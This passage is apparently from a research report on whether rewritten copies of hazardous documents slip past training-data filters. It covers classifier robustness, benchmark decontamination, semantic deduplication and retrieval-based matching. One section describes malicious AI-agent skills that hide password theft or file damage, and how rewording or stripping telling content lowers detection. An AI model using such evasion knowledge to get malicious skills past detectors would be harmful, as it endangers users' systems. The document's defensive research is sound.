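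Reusing an old filter is a concern if model-written text has become more common since the filter was built. The concern is smaller for these two models, because their knowledge ends in June 2024, soon after GPT-4o came out. It would be greater for GPT-6 Astra, which was trained on some data from August 2026, but OpenAI hasn't made clear whether Astra's filters are based on the older ones. The data section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mentions only a "data processing pipeline", whose one stated purpose is to reduce personal information.

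European Union rules now require developers to publish a summary of their training content. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists keyword rules, hash-matching and classifiers among the methods the company may use. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. An ordinary text hash changes completely if a single letter changes, so matching on such hashes would miss every rewrite. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 5, lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking".

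Both companies were answering a question about illegal content, though, and much hazardous science is legal to publish, so a developer can complete the form without mentioning a hazard filter. The summaries are more informative about where rewrites could come from, since both companies list Common Crawl and model-written data among their sources.

Google gives the least detail about hazardous knowledge. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* mentions "safety filtering" and lists pornographic, violent and child sexual abuse material as examples of what the company removes. For training data, the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to that card, and the *Gemini 3.7 Flash* card refers them to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card. The *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* mentions semantic deduplication, which could in principle remove rewrites, but only for training videos.

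None of the three companies reports a hazard filter's recall on any kind of text in these descriptions of their data, so outsiders can't estimate how many rewrites get through, even if they know how many are on the web.

They can look for indirect signs in a model's test scores, but these are hard to interpret. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)*, an online discussion, one contributor noticed that the model did about as well on a virology test as comparable OpenAI models. The contributor guessed that the filter had very little effect, but still put the chance of a big effect at about 40%. OpenAI had reportedly used the same filter for GPT-4o, so comparing OpenAI's models may not reveal much about the filter's effect.

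Stella Biderman, who leads EleutherAI, told Fortune that AI companies keep quiet about pretraining because of competition and copyright risks (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). A company could publish its filter's recall on human-written pages and on model-written rewrites of them without releasing the classifier, the rules or any of the documents, so the figures would probably add little to either risk.

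## What rewriting does to other text classifiers

Researchers in other fields have tested their classifiers on texts before and after rewriting, and the results range from almost no change to a near-total loss of detection.

Rewriting should do far more damage to a classifier that relies on wording, punctuation and sentence rhythm than to one that relies on the facts or instructions in a text, such as the fact that amylases turn starch into maltose. Most real classifiers use some of both style and content, and an ordinary test score doesn't show how much they rely on each.

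### Malicious add-ons for AI agents

The closest parallel to a hazard filter is a detector of malicious agent skills. A skill is an add-on for an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use other software), and consists mainly of a text file of instructions. People share skills through public registries, and some skills contain instructions to steal passwords or damage files. In *SkillScreen*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter language model on 6,814 labelled skills to score how likely each instruction file is to be malicious.

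At the standard threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flagged 3.3% of harmless skills in the main test. Huang and colleagues also chose a much lower threshold, between 0.008 and 0.018, to catch 99% of malicious skills. At this lower threshold, which is close to EleutherAI's 0.0105, the detector wrongly flagged 20% to 24% of harmless skills.

The rewriting test used a sample of 200 malicious skills that the detector had not trained on. GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, rewrote each one in two ways. One version reworded every sentence but kept all commands, code, links and file names. The other version's text left out the content that suggested the skill was malicious. Four copies of the detector, each trained separately, scored all the versions.

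| Version of the 200 skills | Average recall, standard threshold | Average recall, low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.6% | 99.8% |
| Every sentence reworded | 96.0% | 99.6% |
| Telling content no longer in the text | 67.5% | 87.0% |

Rewording the skills lowered the detection rate of each copy of the detector by at most one percentage point, or two skills. With the telling content removed, each copy detected 50 to 72 fewer of the 200 skills at the standard threshold and 23 to 29 fewer at the low one. Huang and colleagues conclude that the detector responds to what a skill does, regardless of how it is worded.

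The reworded version is the one that resembles paraphrase laundering. A skill can stay dangerous even when its instruction file no longer shows the danger, because the skill may include other files. A training document with its hazardous detail removed is more like the lay retelling about bread, so a hazard filter that keeps it lets little hazardous information through.

The small loss from rewording is encouraging, but the test was easy in one respect because the rewording left every command unchanged. The commands are often what makes a skill malicious, so a detector that only recognised suspicious commands could also have passed. They play the same role as the technical terms that EleutherAI's rewrites mostly kept. Huang and colleagues did not repeat the test with their simplest baseline, which counts words and word pairs, so it is unclear whether a cruder classifier would have lost more.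 They also didn't reword any harmless skills, so we can't tell from this test whether rewriting causes false alarms.

Other results in the paper suggest that the detector relies partly on style. In one collection, the harmless and malicious skills share a template and differ only in their commands. When Huang and colleagues kept this collection out of the training data, every copy of the detector flagged all 90 malicious skills and all 90 harmless ones. One of the harmless skills only looks up basic system information, yet every copy scored it above 0.999. GPT-5.5, given a written prompt to classify the same skills, flagged none of the harmless ones.

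The training data may explain this. About half of the malicious skills in it, and three quarters of those in the main test, come from collections with no harmless skills. A detector can therefore do well partly by recognising a collection's layout and phrasing. That might also be why the detector still caught two thirds of the skills after the content that showed they were malicious was removed.

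Unfamiliar harmless text was a bigger problem than rewording. When the test skills came from collections outside the training data, the false-positive rate at the standard threshold was 36.0%. A hazard classifier trained mostly on human-written papers might also wrongly flag harmless model-written pages.

### Detectors that rely on style

Katyal (2026), in *Account-history features for social bot detection*, tested a classifier that tries to identify automated Twitter accounts using only surface features, such as the number of words, links, hashtags and capital letters in an account's profile description and one of its tweets. After Katyal edited the bots' tweets, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785.

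AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen bot higher than a randomly chosen human account. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1 and random guessing gives 0.5, so the edits removed about a sixth of the classifier's advantage over random guessing (0.057 / 0.342).

The edits followed simple rules and were not a model's paraphrases. They reduced links, hashtags and mentions to levels typical of human tweets and replaced long runs of capitals, but did not change the vocabulary or phrasing. Katyal also tried shifting the counts themselves towards human values, and the AUC fell to 0.466, slightly worse than guessing. The classifier had no information about content to use once its surface cues were gone.

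Editing the tweets had essentially no effect on a separate classifier that used account age, follower counts and other account history, since the edits don't change any of these. A hazard filter has fewer signals of this kind. It could use the site a page comes from, but people can post a chatbot's answer almost anywhere.

Detectors of AI-written text can also fail badly. Madler cites a 2023 experiment in which paraphrasing cut the recall of one detector, DetectGPT, from 70.3% to 4.6% at a false-positive rate of 1%. DetectGPT relies on how predictable a text's wording is to a language model, which paraphrasing changes.

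Mady and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, found a smaller drop. They trained detectors on HC3 PLUS, which has answers by people and by ChatGPT to the same questions, along with translations, summaries and paraphrases. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall on AI text and on human text. A detector built on the language model BERT scored 98.3% on the question-answering test and 86.0% on the test with translations, summaries and paraphrases. One built on RoBERTa, a related model, scored 99.5% and 86.6%.

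These drops of 12 to 13 points may not be due to rewriting alone. The scores come from separate test sets of about 25,000 and 38,000 texts, which may differ in other ways.

Most of the lost accuracy also seems to come from false alarms, where human text is labeled as AI. For Mady and colleagues' best detector, recall on AI text was 99.9% on the question-answering test and 91.9% on the other test, a difference of eight points. Recall on human text differed by nearly 18 points, from 99.4% to 81.8%. The figure of 12 to 13 points therefore overstates how much AI text got past this detector.

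Changing the model that wrote the text had a similar effect to rewriting. The same detector caught 99.6% of answers by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but only 82.7% of 1,000 answers by the newer Gemini 3.0 Pro. EleutherAI's classifier, which was trained only on rewrites by Llama models, could likewise lose recall on rewrites by other models.

### The organisation of a text

Madler's own detector classifies blog posts by how they are organised, which is something between content and style. A language model answered 176 questions about each post, such as whether it stated its thesis before the first section. A classifier used the answers to decide whether a person or a model had written the post. The subject of a post was little help in classifying it, because each model-written post followed a brief based on a human-written one.

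The five models then reworded their own posts, 1,450 in all, and 98.2% of the new versions kept every claim. The classifier's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for the human and AI classes, fell from 97.0 to 96.1. It mistook only 18 AI posts for human writing, up from 9.

A classifier that used only 27 style features also lost just one point, from 88.1 to 87.1. The rewording may therefore have been too light to test whether organisation survives it better than style does, as the previous result seems to show. The models edited passages with typical marks of AI writing and left an average of 27% of a post's 13-word runs intact. Madler's comparison of original and reworded posts also leaves out his word-based detectors, which had scored between 99.3 and 100 on the originals.

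Even a heavier rewording would provide little evidence about hazard filters, because they should catch an exam as readily as the paper it is based on, no matter how differently the two are organised.

### Why authorship detectors are a weak analogy

An authorship detector relies on traces of whoever wrote the text, and rewriting replaces many of those traces by design. Rewriting can also make the correct label unclear, because when a model rewrites a person's article, the ideas are still the person's but the wording is the model's. A hazard filter doesn't have this labeling problem, because a rewrite that keeps the hazardous detail should get the same label as its source document.

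Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, measured how much the origin of a text affects detection. They had each of four open-weight models rewrite 1,800 human texts, write new texts on the same topics, and then rewrite its own texts. The table gives the recall of the two best detectors at thresholds that wrongly flag 1% of human texts.

| Text | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 91.2% | 93.5% |
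| Written by a model, then rewritten by the same model | 78.3% | 83.0% |
| Written by a person, then rewritten by a model | 30.8% | 15.1% |

The rewriting instructions were nearly the same in both cases, so rewriting by itself does not predict the loss. Perrone and Romano link the gap to both who wrote the original and how heavily the models changed it.

A developer could also try to prevent paraphrase laundering by removing all AI-written pages from the corpus. At this false-positive rate, the two detectors would miss 69% to 85% of model rewrites of human documents, which include reworded scientific papers. They might do better on answers that a chatbot writes from memory, which are closer to the texts written from a topic. But the four models have only three to nine billion parameters, and text from newer models may be harder to detect. The developer would also lose a lot of harmless text,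 since Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI writing on about a third of recent English pages.

### Training on rewrites

One remedy is to include rewrites in a classifier's training data, as EleutherAI did for its biology filter. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares classifiers trained with and without paraphrased texts. The classifiers sort texts into four classes: human writing, light AI editing, heavy AI rewriting and full AI authorship. A separate model paraphrased the texts in the three AI classes once or twice, and each paraphrase kept the label of its original.

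The table gives accuracy for news articles, with GPT-4o as the AI writer. The last column uses paraphrases by GPT-5.1, whose output was not in the training data.

| Training data | Originals | One round of paraphrases added | Two rounds added | Paraphrases by GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 98.1% | 77.0% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| One round added | 98.6% | 94.8% | 93.2% | 86.9% |
| Two rounds added | 96.4% | 94.0% | 92.4% | 87.2% |

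Training on one round of paraphrases restored most of the lost accuracy, and a second round brought no clear benefit. Training on only a quarter of the first-round paraphrases raised accuracy on the one-round test from 77.0% to 90.8%.

The effect on the paraphrases themselves was probably larger, because the test sets appear to mix them with originals. If the one-round test has three paraphrases for every four originals, accuracy on the paraphrases alone can be estimated from the table:

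- Without paraphrases in training, it is (7 × 77.0 − 4 × 98.1) / 3, or about 49%.
- With one round in training, it is (7 × 94.8 − 4 × 98.6) / 3, or about 90%.

The GPT-5.1 results are the most relevant to paraphrase laundering, since a developer can't know which model will restate a removed document. Training on another model's paraphrases helped a lot, but about 13% of the texts were still misclassified. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the AI writer, accuracy on GPT-5.1's paraphrases rose from 49.0% to 81.3%.

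Some of the gain may come from a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues never paraphrased the purely human texts, so a classifier could learn that text in the paraphrasing model's style was never in the human class. That shortcut can't explain the whole improvement, because the classifier also had to tell the three AI classes apart. A developer training a hazard classifier could avoid the shortcut by rewriting harmless documents as often as hazardous ones.

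*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) reports that adding paraphrases to the training data of an AI-text detector slightly improved its accuracy on the reworded part of HC3 PLUS, but made it substantially less robust on text from other domains. The paper attributes this loss of robustness to training the detector to treat texts with the same meaning alike, which makes it less sensitive to the subtle differences in style that mark AI writing.

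This conflict should be much smaller for a hazard filter, because two texts with the same hazardous content ought to get the same score. Training on rewrites may therefore work better for hazard filters than for authorship detectors, as long as the rewrites come from several models and some of the original documents are harmless.

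## Searching training data for reworded test questions

Unlike a classifier, which scores each document on its own, matching compares training data directly with the documents a developer has already removed. Researchers have studied matching most closely in benchmark decontamination, the removal of test questions from training data. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions used to measure what models can do. A model trained on those questions, or even reworded versions of them, can score higher than its ability justifies.

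Searching training data for reworded test questions is the closest studied parallel to searching it for rewrites of filtered hazardous documents. In both cases, the developer has a list of texts that must not be in the corpus and has to find reworded versions of them. Test questions are harmless, so researchers can publish the pairs they compared and how often each method failed.

Most developers that describe their decontamination look for runs of words shared by the training data and the test questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source language models, describes scanning the training data for runs of eight tokens that match questions from 208 benchmarks. It acknowledges that the scan won't find paraphrased or translated questions.

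### Three subjects, four methods

*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of finding reworded questions from three MMLU subjects. Each test had 100 pairs of a question and its rewrite, plus 100 random pairs. The table gives F1 scores on English rewrites. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | Abstract algebra | Sociology | US history |
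|---|---|---|---|
| Shared 10-word runs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Embeddings, Multi-QA model | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.805 |
| Embeddings, multilingual model | 0.934 | 0.985 | 0.111 |
| Embedding search, then a language-model judge | 0.960 | 0.940 | 0.970 |

The zeros in the first row are partly guaranteed because Yang and colleagues had the model redo any rewrite that an overlap check still caught. Lighter rewording, like that in Madler's test, leaves more overlapping text to find.

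The embedding scores are more informative, because they vary so much by subject. With 100 rewrites and 100 random pairs, F1 depends on two counts:

F1 = 2 × rewrites caught / (rewrites caught + false alarms + 100)

Yang and colleagues also ran each method on exact copies of the questions, which makes it possible to estimate both counts for US history:

1. On exact copies, the Multi-QA model scored 0.980. If it caught all 100 copies, it raised about four false alarms, since 200 / 204 = 0.980.
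2. If it raised the same four false alarms in the test with rewrites, a score of 0.805 means it caught about 70 rewrites, since 140 / 174 = 0.805.
3. The same steps for the multilingual model give two false alarms and only six rewrites caught, since 12 / 108 = 0.111.

Both models therefore failed on US history mainly by missing rewrites. The multilingual model's result is odd because it scored 0.985 on the same subject when the rewrites were in Chinese, even though translation changes the wording more than an English paraphrase does. Yang and colleagues don't explain this, so the figure of six may reflect one model or one test more than embeddings in general.

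The Multi-QA model scored between 0 and 0.179 on the Chinese rewrites, while the multilingual model scored at least 0.939 on them in all three subjects. A developer who wants to catch translations therefore needs a multilingual embedding model.

### Why no single threshold fits

Yang and colleagues used a cosine similarity cut-off of 0.5 for all three subjects. To see whether another value would work better, they measured how similar different questions within a subject were to each other, and found that it depended on the subject. A cut-off of 0.8 worked for algebra but missed rewrites in sociology, while 0.4 would have raised many false alarms in algebra.

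Algebra questions probably resemble each other because they share so much vocabulary. Two questions about finite groups can have the same phrasing and answer options but different answers. An embedding model places them close together, so only a high similarity cut-off can separate a rewrite from an unrelated question.

The right cut-off also depends on the embedding model. For questions from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Yang and colleagues raised it to 0.6 for Multi-QA and to 0.9 for a model that specialises in code. A developer searching for removed documents would have to measure how closely papers in each subject resemble each other, since virology papers may be more or less alike than radiation papers, and measure again after changing the embedding model.

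Even at a rate of two false alarms per 100 pairs, comparing one question with a million texts on the same subject would produce 20,000 false alarms.

### A search, then a judge

The last method in the table doesn't use a similarity threshold. For each test question, it finds the k training texts with the most similar embeddings. A language model then compares each text with the question and decides whether the text is a rewrite of it. Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge.

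The search combined with the judge raised no false alarms on the MMLU pairs, so its recall on English rewrites can be calculated from its F1 scores: about 92% for algebra, 89% for sociology and 94% for US history. In algebra and sociology, the Multi-QA embeddings alone caught more, about 99 and 98 of the 100 rewrites. A judge can only reject matches that the search proposes, just as EleutherAI's classifier can only clear documents that the blocklist has flagged. Adding the judge improves precision and gives recall that changes little between subjects.

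The test mainly measures the judge, because Yang and colleagues had already paired each rewrite with its original. In a real corpus, the search has to find the rewrite first. They also ran the method on real training sets and found rewrites of HumanEval questions in several. The judge matched 21 of the 164 HumanEval questions to an exercise in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model wrote.

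That resembles accidental paraphrase laundering, since a model seems to have reworded test questions while producing training data for another purpose. But some of the 21 tasks, such as writing a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, are so common that the model could have learned them anywhere.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a language model report from the chip company Nvidia, describes a newer version of the two-step search. The search shortlists pairs using both shared runs of words and embeddings, because embeddings catch paraphrases but can also match texts that are only similar in style. Before the comparison, the pipeline reduces each training sample to its problem statement and removes templates that recur across a dataset. The judge then classifies each shortlisted pair, for example as a direct copy, a paraphrase or only a similarity in style, and rates how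 severe the overlap is. Nvidia removes only the severe cases.

Nvidia tested the pipeline on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, mixed with a similar number of unrelated texts from the same fields. The alterations included typos, cropping, paraphrases, translations and more abstract restatements. The pipeline caught 87.5% of the altered questions from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, and 79.1% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. It wrongly flagged only one of the unrelated texts.

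The pipeline removed 20,671 samples, or about 0.09%, from Nvidia's actual post-training data (the text for the later stages of training). The judge rated only about 3% of the shortlisted pairs as severe overlap. The shortlist is deliberately broad, so the 3% isn't a fair measure of embeddings, but it shows that removing everything on such a list would delete a lot of harmless text.

### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

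In both tests, the researchers knew where the rewrites were because they had made them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for duplicates that were already in a real corpus. They chose Olmo 3, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the model's training data.

The search was for semantic duplicates of test questions. A training text counts as one here if learning to solve its task is enough to solve the test question. This includes rewrites of the question and texts that someone wrote independently about the same task or a more general one.

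The search had four steps:

1. They embedded a 1% random sample of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text, and then every benchmark question.
2. For each question, they took the 0.1% of texts with the highest cosine similarity in each of five training datasets. From these they picked either the top 100 or a random 100.
3. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged whether each pair was a duplicate and what kind.
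4. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro, checked the pairs that the first judge had flagged.

Two benchmarks went through all four steps. MBPP contains short Python exercises, and CodeForces contains programming competition problems. The judge found at least one duplicate for every MBPP question and for 75.9% of the CodeForces problems.

To check the first judge, Spiesberger and colleagues labelled 190 pairs by hand. The judge missed at most 4% of the pairs in which both texts set the same task. When the training text set a broader task that included the test question, it missed 16.5% of the pairs for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces. The 30.4% figure comes from only 23 problems, so the true rate could be much higher or lower. The judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the pairs that weren't duplicates.

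The misses on broader tasks are the most relevant to hazardous text. A web page may restate part of a removed paper among much other material, and a judge could overlook that part in the same way.

### What standard methods would have removed

Spiesberger and colleagues then rebuilt several developers' published decontamination methods and ran them on the confirmed duplicates. The table shows the share each method would have removed.

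| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character strings, as for GPT-4 | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Shared 13-word runs, as for GPT-3 | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full method | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full method | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The combined row also includes three methods that the table leaves out, two of them specific to code. No single method removed more than about 6.5% of the duplicates.

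These figures don't measure recall on rewrites, because most of the pairs were not rewrites. Spiesberger and colleagues sorted the pairs by type and found that 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of a sample of MBPP pairs contained different problems that the same algorithm solves. Only 9.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 19.3% of the MBPP sample were paraphrases in the same language. One MBPP question asks for a Python function that calculates the volume of a sphere. Its duplicate is a short function in another programming language that does the same calculation and could have been written without rewording the question.

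Combining the two sets of results still gives a rough upper limit on how well the standard methods handle restatements. Near-verbatim copies, paraphrases and translations (including those into another programming language) make up about 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. Suppose everything the standard methods removed was one of these:

- For CodeForces, they caught at most 10.87 / 27.1, or about 40%.
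- For MBPP, they caught at most 0.57 / 30.4, or about 2%.

There may also be a selection effect, because the Olmo team had already decontaminated its data, which may have removed the duplicates that are easiest to catch by matching words. This can't be the full explanation, since decontamination also missed exact copies. At least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in one of the post-training datasets. The team has since fixed this.

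Matching words is still the norm. Spiesberger and colleagues reviewed the published methods for nine models or model families, including Claude Opus 4.5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. Every method that a developer named compares strings. Google mentions a semantic method for Gemini 2.5 but gives no details.

### What a high similarity score means

Judged pairs with higher cosine similarity were more likely to be duplicates. Below about 0.35, fewer than 1% of the pairs were duplicates. The share rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7, and above 0.8 it was between 60% and 85%.

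A developer who deleted everything above 0.8 would therefore be wrong in 15% to 40% of cases. Recall could also be low, because far more pairs have middling scores than very high ones. For example, if 1,000 pairs scored above 0.8 and 70% of them were duplicates, while 20,000 pairs scored between 0.5 and 0.6 and 20% of them were duplicates, the high band would contain 700 duplicates and the middle band 4,000. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest a practical cut-off between 0.5 and 0.6, but at that level a developer needs a judge to separate the duplicates from the false matches.

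The search also has to look beyond the closest match. Only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems had a duplicate as their top match, but 75.9% had one in the top 100. For MBPP, the top match was enough for about 90% of the questions. Yang and colleagues checked only the top match when they searched CodeAlpaca, so they may have missed some rewrites.

Having a large model read 100 candidates for each text takes a lot of compute, so Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller open models on the judge's labels. One caught 83.6% of the CodeForces duplicates in a held-out set and the other caught 89.3% of the MBPP duplicates, both with a precision of at least 97%. Because the labels came from the judge, these figures measure agreement with it, and the smaller models may make the same mistakes. A quarter of the pairs in the held-out sets were duplicates, so precision would be lower on a shortlist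 with a smaller share of duplicates.

### Near-matching phrases

Embedding a whole passage discards the exact order of its words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) combines word matching with embeddings. Its search tool looks for a phrase in the corpus but uses embeddings of single words to let each word differ slightly. It can also skip or add words, at a penalty.

The tool builds up the phrase one word at a time, because trying every combination of similar words would take far too long. For "olympics gold medal", it first lists words similar to "olympics" and keeps those that occur in the corpus. It then extends each with words similar to "gold", keeps the phrases that occur, and does the same for "medal". Most combinations never occur, so the list stays manageable. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.3 seconds.

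The similarity of two phrases with the same number of words is:

similarity = 1 − log₁₀₀₀₀(1 + Σ(10000^(1 − cᵢ) − 1))

Here cᵢ is the cosine similarity between the words in position i, and identical words add nothing to the sum. The least similar words have by far the most effect. A ten-word phrase scores 0.63 if two of its words have a similarity of 0.7 to their counterparts and the rest are identical. With three such words, it scores 0.59.

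To find leaked test questions, Yoneda and colleagues searched the corpus for every ten-token run in each question. They flagged a question if at least 80% of its runs had a match scoring 0.6 or more. Among 2,564 questions from seven benchmarks, exact matching flagged 338. The tolerant search added 36, and a manual check confirmed 29 of them. Of those 29, 18 appeared in the corpus with small changes, such as an extra comma, and 11 appeared as the same problem with different numbers.

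This is a gain of about 9% over exact matching (29 / 338), with few false alarms, but the extra matches are only lightly edited. The tool compares words one by one, in order, so it can't match "U.S." with "United States", and a rewrite that rearranges its sentences would break most of the matching runs. It would probably find few or no matches between the bread paragraph and its close rewrite. For paraphrase laundering, it could be a first check that takes little compute and catches lightly edited copies of removed documents.

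### Short questions and long documents

Test questions differ from hazardous documents in ways that affect how far these results carry over, most obviously in length. Many test questions are a sentence or two long and set a single task, so one embedding can represent the whole text. A scientific paper makes many points, and a chatbot's answer may restate only one of them. The paper's embedding could then be quite far from the answer's, even if the answer repeats every fact in one of the paper's paragraphs. A developer would have to compare passages instead of whole documents.

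A faithful rewrite of a long passage could also be easier to detect than a reworded one-line question, because it must keep many of the original's facts and so gives a judge more evidence.

However, the judge would need a different standard for hazardous documents. It can compare programming problems by whether solving one text's task would solve the other's, but for a hazardous document it has to assess how much dangerous detail remains in the rewrite. Nvidia's judge, which rates how severe each overlap is, comes closer to what a developer would need than a judge that only answers yes or no.

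False alarms would often do less harm in a hazard filter than in decontamination. A different question about US history is harmless training text that a developer has no reason to delete, but a document that closely resembles a removed paper may be hazardous even if nobody derived it from that paper. Spiesberger and colleagues' broad definition of a duplicate would therefore suit a hazard filter well, although a developer couldn't use it to tell rewrites from documents written independently.

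EleutherAI's list would also be much longer than Nvidia's. Nvidia's pipeline found matches for 1,808 benchmark questions, or 6.0% of the total, so its list had about 30,000 entries. EleutherAI's list would have about 3.9 million entries, 130 times as many, even if it included only the removed documents that Llama would have labelled as containing proxy knowledge.

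## Matching new documents against an index of removed ones

To search for rewrites of hazardous documents, a developer needs a list of the documents it removed, just as decontamination starts from a list of test questions. Deduplication, the usual tool for finding and removing repeated or near-repeated documents in a corpus, doesn't keep such a list. Some kinds of deduplication compare meaning and can recognise a rewrite, but only while the original is still in the corpus.

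### How semantic deduplication works

Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues (2023), in *SemDeDup*, described a method that several later data pipelines have adopted:

1. A pre-trained model turns each document into an embedding.
2. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into k clusters of similar documents.
3. Within each cluster, the program computes the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Pairs above a threshold count as semantic duplicates. The program keeps one document from each group of duplicates and deletes the rest.

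Clustering makes the method practical by reducing the number of comparisons. Checking every pair among n documents takes on the order of n² comparisons, but checking only the pairs within k clusters of equal size takes on the order of n²/k. Abbas and colleagues used 50,000 clusters for a set of 440 million captioned images and 11,000 for C4, a collection of web pages. However, the program misses duplicates that fall into different clusters, because it never compares them.

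When Abbas and colleagues deleted half of the images, a model's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test fell by less than half a percentage point. On C4, models trained on the 80% of the text that their method kept did as well as models trained on the 96% that an n-gram method kept. The text duplicates their method found were mostly template pages that differed in a place name or a few other words. At looser thresholds, it also grouped separate advertisements for Nike shoes. Abbas and colleagues did not test it on paraphrases written by a language model.

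They also set the threshold by hand to reach a chosen dataset size. That is reasonable for saving compute, but a developer looking for hazardous rewrites would need to set it according to the share of known rewrites it catches.

Recent pipelines keep the same design. The documentation for NeMo Curator, Nvidia's data-cleaning tool, lists nearly identical steps. *CuraWeb* (2026) first removes pages with overlapping n-grams, then compares the meaning of those that remain. It gives 0.95 as a typical fixed similarity threshold, but uses a weighted vote instead for pairs between 0.90 and 1.00 to avoid deleting too much. *Fine-T2I* (2026), which deduplicates model-written prompts for image generators, uses 0.8. Spiesberger and colleagues suggested 0.5 to 0.6 for finding reworded test questions. These numbers come from different embedding models, but a threshold set high to avoid deleting distinct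 pages will probably miss many rewrites.

### Filter first or deduplicate first

The order of filtering and deduplication affects how much hazardous content survives. Suppose a crawl contains one hazardous paper and four rewrites of it. The filter catches 98% of hazardous originals and 60% of their rewrites, its misses are independent, and deduplication recognises all five texts as duplicates.

- If the developer filters first, at least one of the five survives with a probability of 1 − 0.98 × 0.6⁴, or 87%. Deduplication then only reduces the survivors to a single copy.
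- If the developer deduplicates first and keeps one of the five at random, the filter has one chance to catch it. The content survives with a probability of 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 32%.
- If the filter only labels documents, and the developer then deletes every group that contains a flagged one, the content survives only if the filter misses all five. The probability is 0.02 × 0.4⁴, or 0.05%.

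Real misses are not independent, so the last figure is too optimistic, but the ranking should hold. O'Brien and colleagues filtered a version of DCLM that Zyphra had already deduplicated. Deduplicating before filtering is the better of the two usual orders, provided the deduplication compares meaning and not just wording.

All three calculations assume that the paper and its rewrites are in the same corpus. If the paper is still online, the next crawl may well include it, and the filter can flag it again. But the paper may be missing from the new corpus because the site took it down or blocked crawlers, or because the developer used only a sample of the crawl. The rewrite then has no original to match, and ordinary deduplication treats it as new text.

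The remedy is to keep an index of removed documents and check every new crawl against it. Some of the tools for this already exist. *PUFFER* (2026) addresses deduplication of growing corpora, but it uses fuzzy deduplication, which usually looks for overlapping wording and would miss most rewrites. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) describes deduplicating training videos with SemDeDup's approach, then reusing the embeddings to build a search engine for the whole training set. A hazard index would need a similar search engine for the removed documents.

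### A store of past outputs

The best precedent for such an index comes from work on detecting AI-written text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that a company store everything its model writes. To check a new text, the company searches the store for the most similar entry and flags the text if the similarity is above a threshold T:

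flag the text if max over i of sim(new text, stored text i) > T

A detector that compares new text with a model's stored outputs could store the removed documents instead and check new documents against those. Paraphrasing weakens this method less than it weakens detectors such as DetectGPT, because the comparison doesn't depend on whether a text sounds like a person or a model.

Krishna and colleagues tested the idea on two stores of 15 million model-written passages, one in the style of Project Gutenberg books and one in the style of Wikipedia. They paraphrased 2,000 passages and set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts.

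| Store | Paraphrases caught, 1 million entries | Paraphrases caught, 15 million entries |
|---|---|---|
| Project Gutenberg | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Wikipedia | 90.0% | 80.4% |

Recall falls as the store grows because a human-written text is more likely to resemble some entry by chance, so the threshold has to rise to keep false alarms at 1%. EleutherAI's strong blocklist removed roughly 34.5 million pages, of which about 3.9 million contained proxy knowledge. If recall on Wikipedia keeps falling by the same amount for every tenfold increase in entries, it would be about 77% with all the removed pages in the index and 85% with only those containing proxy knowledge. This extrapolation is crude, but it gives a developer a reason to leave harmless pages out of the index.

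A second reason to leave them out is that an index of everything removed would consist mostly of the blocklist's false alarms, so the search would flag new harmless pages for resembling harmless pages already removed.

Krishna and colleagues found that BM25 worked better than an embedding model for finding paraphrased text. BM25 is an older search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. In one test, a paraphraser had reordered the content and changed roughly 60% of the wording in three models' answers to the same questions. BM25 caught 94% to 96% of the paraphrases, and the embeddings caught 75% to 85%.

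One likely reason is that the human texts in this test answered the same questions as the models. They were close in meaning to the stored answers, so the embedding threshold had to be high. This is less of a problem for a hazard filter, which should usually remove such close matches too. BM25 should do well on rewrites that keep the original's technical terms, like the close rewrite of the bread paragraph, and badly on lay retellings and translations. A developer could run both methods and flag any document that either one matches, but this would produce more false alarms.

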